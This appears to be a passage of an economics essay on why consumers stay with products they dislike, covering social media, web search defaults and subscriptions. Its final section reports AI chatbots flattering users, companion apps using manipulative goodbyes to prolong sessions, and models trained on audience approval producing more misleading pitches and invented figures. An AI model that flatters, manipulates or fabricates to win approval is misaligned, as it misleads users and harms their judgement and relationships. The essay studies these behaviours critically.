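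A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared people who stayed off a platform for six weeks with people who stayed off for only the first week. Staying off Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either improvement would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. Both experiments took place just before elections, when these platforms may be unusually unpleasant.

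People demanded $50 or $100 to give up something that was making them slightly less happy, which is evidence against inferring benefits from prices. But the results are also hard to reconcile with the −$79 figure. The participants left while nearly all their friends stayed, so they should have felt worse if exclusion were as painful as that figure implies.

One explanation is that the price people ask covers things a mood survey misses, such as knowing the news or hearing about a party. The study of job and career choices found that people often want things they don't expect to make them happier. Another explanation is that people overestimate how much they will miss an app, which would fit the lower prices they asked after trying life without Facebook. If so, the trap depends partly on a mistake that a few weeks away from the app could correct.

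The best evidence on whole communities comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one at a time. In a 2022 paper, Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the mental health of students at colleges that had Facebook with that of students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They reported that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That is close to what one person gains by leaving alone, so it does not suggest that leaving together would improve people's mood much more. The comparison is rough, because the Facebook of 2005 had no algorithmic feed and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

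### Habit and self-control

People stay on apps they dislike for reasons other than exclusion. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song studied two of them in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 Americans who installed a tracking app on their Android phones. The app recorded an average of about two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers combined.

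To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants to use these apps less for three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. To test for self-control problems, the researchers let other participants set daily limits on their own future use, much as the Philippine bank let smokers lock up their money. Nobody paid these participants to set limits, but they cut their use by about 16%.

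The researchers then used a model with present bias to estimate how much people would use the apps if they could stick to their own plans. They concluded that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, cause about 31% of use. That share depends on the model, but the lasting effect of the payments and the popularity of the limits do not. Defenders of consumer choice could point to the other 69%, though the model takes other people's use as given, so some of that use may come from fear of missing out.

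The students in the TikTok and Instagram experiment show signs of both problems. Asked to rank three outcomes, 33% of TikTok users put "only I leave" first. They could have left at any time for free, but just 8% were willing to leave without payment. Some students seem to want to leave but don't act on it, like a smoker who plans to quit tomorrow.

The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without an app why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned fear of missing out and 11% addiction. For TikTok the figures were 40% and 33%, perhaps because TikTok relies less on people's existing friends. This counts against the theory that exclusion explains everything, because users would pay more to be rid of TikTok even though fewer of them mention fear of missing out. Some users may have wanted help taking a break they could not manage alone.

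### Australia's law for under-16s

Australia is the first country to attempt a collective exit by law. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. In principle the law solves Mia's problem, because no child has to leave first.

Most children have not left the restricted platforms. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 families just before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months later. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using at least one of these platforms fell less, since children can watch some material without an account. It went from nearly 86%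 to just over 81%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*.

Platforms had earlier removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans*, but one child can hold several accounts and open new ones. Half the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

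A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that participants' daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the before-and-after figures suggest.

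Children's views of what is normal changed more than their behaviour did. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. This is how a trap would loosen, because staying out gets easier as others leave. But eSafety compared the same families before and after the law, so the publicity around it could also explain the change.

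Well-being hardly changed, and 65.4% of children said the law had not affected them. This is weak evidence about whether children would be better off without social media, because so few of them stopped using it. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, and the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that in October 2026 Australia's communications minister said she expected court action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The High Court could still strike down the law. Reddit and a libertarian group argued before it in November that the law violates constitutional protections for political speech, and The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports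 that the judges have yet to rule.

Until enforcement improves, the law could hurt the children who obey it. If Mia loses her account while 80 of her classmates keep theirs, her loss grows from £22 to £48 a month. She gains from the law only if fewer than 37 classmates stay on the app, and enforcement in Australia is far from achieving that.

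## Web search: when buyers do not or cannot leave

If Mia leaves a social media app, she loses the company of her classmates. Her friends don't care which search engine she uses, so she can switch without that loss, and changing her browser's settings takes about a minute. Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away". If the threat of losing dissatisfied customers disciplines sellers in any market, it should do so in web search.

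Google nevertheless holds about 90% of the world market for web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why. Google may be the best search engine, but a worse firm can also keep its customers for a long time if they rarely compare it with others. In the coffee example, one customer in five compared the two coffees each year, and the worse firm was losing money after three years. If only one in twenty had compared them, it would have stayed in profit for nine years.

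### What holds people in place

A browser sends searches typed in its address bar to a default search engine, which is Google in Google's Chrome and Bing in Microsoft's Edge. A user who mildly prefers the other engine may not bother to change the setting. Someone who never thinks about the setting will keep the default even if she would much prefer the alternative.

Defaults also affect what people know. A Google user who never tries Bing can underestimate its quality for years. Economists call a product an experience good if people have to use it to learn how good it is.

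When people skip the first two results and click on the third, a search engine can learn to rank the third one higher. The engine with the most users therefore has the most click data for improving its results, which may bring it still more users. If this effect is large, someone who leaves Google will find its rivals worse partly because most other users stayed.

### Paying people to try Bing

To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a computer and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The experiment began in spring 2024, and 1,461 people kept the extension for the full two months. About 96% of them had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to the groups in the table.

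| What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Left the default alone | – | 1% |
| Asked people to choose a default | – | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

Asking people to choose made almost no difference. The researchers walked the second group through the settings page, so nobody stayed with Google because switching took effort or because they had forgotten the setting existed. Only 1.2% switched to Bing, so nearly all the Google users at least believed they preferred Google.

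After two weeks with Bing, 33% of those who had taken the money to switch stayed with it when the researchers asked them to choose again with no further payment. These people were probably less attached to Google to begin with, but the table's 22% includes those who turned down the offer, and it is still far above 2.5%. In an exit survey, 66% of those who had chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Bing also gives its users reward points worth up to $10 a month, which may appeal especially to people who answer surveys for money.

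The group that switched for two days shows how much inattention matters. Nobody reminded these people to switch back. Among those who took the offer, Bing's share fell to 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked those still using Bing why, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort.

Many users were nearly indifferent between the two engines. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of searches for two weeks. Others cared a great deal, and about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even when the offer was $25.

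The researchers also secretly made Bing worse for some of the people they were paying $10, by reversing the order of the results on each page. These people clicked on the top result much less often and rated Bing lower. Yet when the payments ended, they were only 3.4 percentage points less likely to stay with it. That difference could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. According to the court that later ruled against Google, the company's own experiments also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. If so, the risk of losing users gives Google little reason to keep its results good.

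### How much of Google's share is preference

The researchers used these results to estimate a model of how people choose between the two engines. In the model, the effort of switching is worth less than a cent, but 34% of users never pay attention to their default. The median Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. This 21-cent drop changes many people's choice because so many are nearly indifferent between the engines. The table gives the model's predictions for American desktop search, counting only Google and Bing.

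| Situation | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome asks new users to choose | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default on Chrome for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
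| Google gives Bing its search data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

On these estimates, inattention and mistaken beliefs account for about 13 points of Google's share, and most of the rest comes from people who prefer it. The surplus estimates also give some support to the case for consumer choice. Almost all of the $5.92 goes to Edge users, many of whom would rather have Google but have never changed the setting. Removing the same obstacles would be worth only 61 cents a year to the average Chrome user.

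Making Bing the default everywhere would hurt people for the same reason. A third of users would never switch back to Google, including some who strongly prefer it. Having people use Bing for a short time and then choose a search engine would avoid that harm and cut Google's share by about 15 percentage points.

The estimate for data comes from Microsoft's records of about 44,000 search terms that were new to Bing. As more people searched for a term, they became more likely to click on the top result, but each doubling of searches added roughly the same small gain. With all of Google's data, people would click on Bing's top result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%. But Bing already has a lot of data. By the same relationship, a newcomer with a thousandth of the whole market's data would gain nearly three times as much as Bing.

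The study covers only computers, although people do much of their searching on phones, where changing a default may be harder. It also takes the quality of both engines as given, apart from the effect of data. If Google faced a rival with a quarter of the market, it might work harder to improve, a benefit to users that these figures leave out. The researchers disclose that one of them has consulted for Google in lawsuits and three have worked at Microsoft's research arm.

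### United States v. Google

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over the contracts that made its search engine the default on other companies' products. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024) reports that he found $26 billion in payments for default positions on phones and browsers had kept competitors from succeeding. According to JD Supra, the contracts closed off about half of the American search market to rivals.

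Spending that much on people who already prefer Google is as puzzling as the Phoebus cartel's fines for long-lived bulbs. The experiment suggests that Google pays because a rival that won the default would keep the users who never look at the setting, and some of the others would discover that they liked it.

Search users pay nothing, but Mehta concluded that Google had raised the price advertisers pay for text ads well above the competitive level. The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of courtroom slides quoting his opinion, adds that Google made the product worse by telling advertisers less about the searches that triggered their ads and giving them less control over the matching. Advertisers can't easily leave while the people they want to reach still use Google. They may well pass part of the cost on to their own customers, who would then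 pay for search indirectly.

The government asked Mehta to ban payments for defaults, require screens on which users choose a search engine, and make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025 he refused all three, but he forbade exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot. According to the Department of Justice, he also ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals and to supply them with search results. A later order limited default contracts to one year. The restrictions run for six years.

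Google can still pay Apple to make it the default, as long as the contract is not exclusive. The experiment suggests that data sharing will do little for Bing, though it may help smaller firms more. The experiment also supports Mehta's caution about banning payments, since a ban might have made Bing the default for many people who like it less than Google. But even with shared data and looser contracts, Google's users will not learn what its rivals are like unless a phone or browser maker chooses to present them with one.

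Both sides have appealed. Google says that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was best for their users (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The states want payments for default placement banned, warning that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

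### Chatbots as new entrants

Like Nintil, Google argues that newcomers keep dominance from lasting. Its post *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) says the company faces intense competition from "well-funded start-ups". Mehta partly agreed. He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades, and he gave this as a reason for milder remedies.

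The rise of ChatGPT is good evidence for this view. Its maker, OpenAI, said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using it every week. Hardly any of them had found it preset on a phone or browser. They sought it out because it did something that a list of links did not, a difference obvious even to people who would never notice a few per cent improvement in Bing. In May 2025 an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time the previous month, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing.

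Google's business has held up so far. Its revenue from search and related advertising was 17% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Google now puts AI-written answers above its search results, and in January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for a new version of its assistant, Siri. Market-share statistics usually compare search engines only with each other, so they miss people who ask a chatbot instead. Revenue could also keep growing for a while even if people took their questions elsewhere, because many of those questions, such as those about homework, never attracted advertisers.

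Entry has therefore given people an alternative to Google without yet costing Google much money. That entry took more than two decades and a new technology, backed by some of the largest investments in corporate history. Koenig (2026), in *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, quotes rivals and academics who fear that Google will dominate AI as well as search. The newcomers may also depend on Google for a while. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports that the technical committee overseeing the remedies told the court in November 2026 that Google could feasibly supply search results to AI companies, with limits on using them to support a chatbot's answers.

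### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Forgetting about a default does a search user very little harm, but someone who forgets about a subscription keeps paying for it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measured how often this happens by tracking what customers do when their bank replaces a payment card. A subscription normally renews automatically, but after the card changes, the customer may have to enter the new number and so decide whether she still wants the service.

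For all ten services in the study, cancellations were much higher in months when subscribers' cards changed. Einav and colleagues estimated that inattention and the bother of cancelling roughly double what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers. In an earlier version, from 2023, they estimated the increase at between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. They also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, a sign that those people managed money less well.

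The doubling probably isn't all waste. Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, points out that the harm depends on why people fail to act. Some may let a service they like lapse because entering a new card number is a nuisance. If so, cancellations after a card change overstate how many subscribers were paying for a service they didn't want.

Even so, forgetfulness on this scale changes which firms do well. Suppose two services each charge $10 a month. Subscribers to one enjoy it for ten months on average and cancel as soon as they lose interest, so it earns $100 from each. Subscribers to the other tire of it after six months but take another ten to cancel, so it earns $160 from each and can outspend the better service on advertising. Competition may return some of the money to customers through free trials and low introductory prices, but forgetful customers would then be subsidizing attentive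 ones.

Sellers can do more than rely on buyers forgetting to cancel. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had signed people up for its Prime service without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

### Are buyers losing their hold on sellers generally?

Search and subscriptions could be unusual. Economists look for market power across the whole economy by estimating markups, the percentage by which price exceeds marginal cost. If making one more kettle costs £10 and it sells for £12.10, the markup is 21%. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that the average markup among publicly listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016.

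If the markup on a kettle that costs £10 to make rises from 21% to 61%, its price rises from £12.10 to £16.10. Someone who would pay £20 for it used to gain £7.90 and now gains £3.90. Someone who would pay £15 used to gain £2.90 and now doesn't buy it, even though it still costs only £10 to make. But a markup can also rise because costs fall. If the kettle now costs £7.52 to make and still sells for £12.10, the markup is again 61%, and every buyer is as well off as before. Buyers have missed a share of the saving, but Nordhaus found that they usually get it in the end.

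Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker and his colleagues inferred markups from how far sales exceeded spending on inputs such as materials and labour, after estimating how much extra output those inputs produced. The economist James Traina objected that companies now spend more on marketing and management, which the main estimate treats as overheads. When he counted this spending as part of the cost of production, most of the rise in markups disappeared. De Loecker and his colleagues replied that profits had risen too, from about 1% of sales to about 8%, which higher overheads alone would not explain.

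The typical company's markup barely changed. Most of the increase came from customers moving to companies that already had high markups. Those customers could have found better products, as the customers who left Beck for Arbor did. It could also be that a few large firms have become harder to leave. We can't tell which from the average.

Hendrik Döpper, Alexander MacKay, Nathan Miller and Joel Stiebale looked more closely at the buyers. In *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, they used prices and sales of American consumer products in more than 100 categories, from 2006 to 2019. They started from a standard result about the price that earns a seller the most profit:

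(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ price sensitivity

Price sensitivity here is the percentage of sales that a product loses when its price rises by 1%. If it loses 3%, the most profitable price is 1.5 times the cost. If it loses 2.5%, the most profitable price is about 1.67 times the cost. The researchers estimated price sensitivity from sales, which let them work out the markup and the cost.

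They found that markups rose by about 30%, while prices rose only slightly faster than inflation. Costs had fallen and buyers had become less sensitive to price, so sellers could keep the savings. This is much better for consumers than a similar rise in markups caused by higher prices. But the costs are inferred using a method that assumes each seller independently sets its most profitable price. If sellers were coordinating, even through pricing software and without an agreement, the cost estimates would be wrong.

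The finding's implications for consumer surplus depend on why people respond less to prices. If they have grown richer, or have found brands that suit them better, they are willing to pay more and may gain more from each purchase despite the higher markup. If they have just stopped comparing prices, an economist will mistake their inattention for willingness to pay and overstate their gains. Sales figures look much the same in both cases, just as a Chrome user who has never thought about Bing looks like one who tried it and went back to Google.

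## Chatbots that flatter: what users reward in AI systems

Many Google users stay because they never think about leaving, so we can infer little about what they want from their loyalty. Chatbot companies get much more frequent feedback. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and OpenAI can train the next version on the ratings. If people approve of the answers that are good for them, this feedback should make consumer choice track welfare better than it does in most markets. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval more weight in training, and ChatGPT began to flatter people.

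### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In one exchange posted on Reddit, the model urged a user to invest $30,000 in a business selling excrement on a stick. A week later, OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

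OpenAI trains a model by giving it a prompt, scoring its responses, and adjusting it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

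OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. The standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the employees who chat with each new model thought this one felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured flattery. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

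By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the new version of GPT‑4o was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had complained.

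Both accounts come from OpenAI, which made the error and called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs-up signal probably contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the signal's effect from those of the other changes.

### How approval becomes selection

Suppose a model gives a flattering answer to 10% of requests for advice and a frank answer to the rest. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones. In each round of training, the developer adjusts the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate. The ratio of flattering to frank answers then grows by a factor of 1.2 every round, so flattery makes up 41% of answers after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. The arithmetic is the same as for the gene whose carriers leave 11 offspring instead of 10. Flattery can spread this way even if nobody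 at the company wants a flattering model and users only slightly prefer flattery.

Developers guard against this by including other signals in the score. Suppose that experts also rate the answers, and give flattering ones 0.5 on average and frank ones 0.7. The developer combines the two ratings using a weight, w:

score = w × users' approval + (1 − w) × experts' rating

| Weight on users' approval | Score of flattering answers | Score of frank answers | Which kind spreads |
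|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | Frank |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.56 | Flattering |

A developer who raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 sees no harm, but a further small increase reverses the direction of selection. This would fit OpenAI's account, in which several changes that seemed harmless separately caused trouble together. It would also explain why a user trial did not reveal the problem. OpenAI judged the trial by users' ratings, their preferences between versions and how much they used the model, and flattery can improve all of these.

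Human raters seem to prefer answers that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. Selection also continues after training, because people return to the chatbots they like, and some pay for subscriptions.

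### Advice after a quarrel

A user may just enjoy being flattered. If so, her thumbs-up would be a fair measure of her welfare. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether flattery does harm when people ask for advice about their own behaviour.

Researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the top-voted reply had blamed the person asking. The models took that person's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top reply said visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

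Reddit users can be wrong, and some of the people they condemned may have deserved the models' support. The researchers therefore also used statements about plainly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Counting only replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed 47% of these, but the typical model took a side on only 1,432 of 6,560 statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones. The ratings of the chatbot come from a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which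 did not yet include the second experiment.

| Effect of flattering replies | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | – | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | – | +13% |

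Among people who discussed their own disputes with a flattering chatbot, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as others did the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, and the effect was about the same. Experience may not correct this misjudgement, because a user who never apologises does not find out how an apology would have gone. The flattery also harms the friend or relative who is still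 waiting for the apology and never used the chatbot.

The ratings are weaker evidence about what a market would select. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants who preferred flattery to condemnation might have rated a chatbot that weighed both sides higher than either version. The researchers also asked about intentions immediately after the chat, and some participants may have apologised the next day anyway.

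### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with a chatbot that acts as a friend, romantic partner or source of emotional support. Most earn money from a mix of advertising, subscriptions and paid extras, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

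Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in conversations on six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the character said it was lonely or was described as physically holding the user back.

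To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own chatbot and paid 1,161 American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
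| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and his colleagues asked people about several feelings and found that curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra messages from those who stayed longer. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in about three-quarters of them the user had repeated that she wanted to leave. Many users were polite, including one who had just been told she could not go and suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

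An app company that treated time spent as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that the manipulative replies were better. It's unclear whether any company chose them for that reason. The models may have picked up the melodrama from fiction, and users created many of the characters on these apps. But by Alchian's reasoning, if clinging replies raise revenue, apps that have them will tend to outgrow apps that don't, regardless of how the replies originated.

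But these tactics may not raise revenue for long. In a final experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. A company that tracked cancellations as well as minutes would probably drop the coercive replies. It would have less reason to drop hints that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which kept people longest and angered few of them. These findings come from single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to see who quit.

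### Moloch's Bargain

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o episode, but a controlled experiment can train a model only on an audience's approval and then check what else has changed. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models that anyone may modify, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The title refers to Alexander's essay about competition.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but to stay true to the product description, biography or article they were given. For each of 1,024 products, for example, a model wrote two pitches, and an audience of 20 chose the one it preferred. In the simpler training method, El and Zou discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to write more like the winner. In the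 other, they also trained it to predict the audience members' comments.

Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience. Its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor from a science-fiction film.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check for deception. The table gives results for the second training method. "Misleading" pitches are those GPT-4o flagged as possibly unfair or deceptive selling, and "invented figures" are numbers that did not appear in the source.

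| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitch | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
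| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, one model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign speeches rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Social media posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour also became more common. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and won more often.

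El and Zou summarise their results more dramatically, reporting that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. A commenter on Language Log, a blog by linguists, complained of "spurious precision". The social media figures describe one model trained in one way, but the sales figures combine the gain from one training method with the deception from the other. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The checker graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds it found exactly the same rate before and after training. Qwen's near-tripling of invented figures on social media is much better supported, since all three rounds gave similar results.

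El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life story. The models again became better at winning, but harmful content increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misleading pitches and populist language still became more common on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not.

Because the audience was simulated, its members could not buy the watch case, notice that it wasn't silicone, return it and warn other people. Buyers punish dishonest sellers in these ways, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. The experiment therefore tests what appeals to people at first impression. Its results may also reflect GPT-4o-mini's stylistic biases as much as any human preference.

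To test whether people shared the simulated audience's preference, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with the simulated audience. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test could not show how they would respond to being misled. A simulated audience would be more realistic in a market where AI systems do the shopping.

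### Complaints in both directions

In April 2025, users outside the small trial objected so loudly to the update that OpenAI withdrew it within days, far sooner than smokers learned that light cigarettes were no safer. Their complaints worked partly because the flattery was so crude. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from before the update, which had drawn no such outcry, and found that it also sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

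OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad results as grounds for blocking it. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in its own tests the model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 was among the 11 models in the Reddit study, and even the least sycophantic of them sided with the person asking far more often than people did. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the study can't show how much chatbots flatter users in late 2026.

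When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained about the loss, and many found GPT-5 cold. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. It said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. According to the Free Press Journal, more than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion.

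OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share understates demand because people on free accounts could no longer choose the model, and given ChatGPT's size, it may still mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the death of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026). Campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). Some users tried to recreate the model themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

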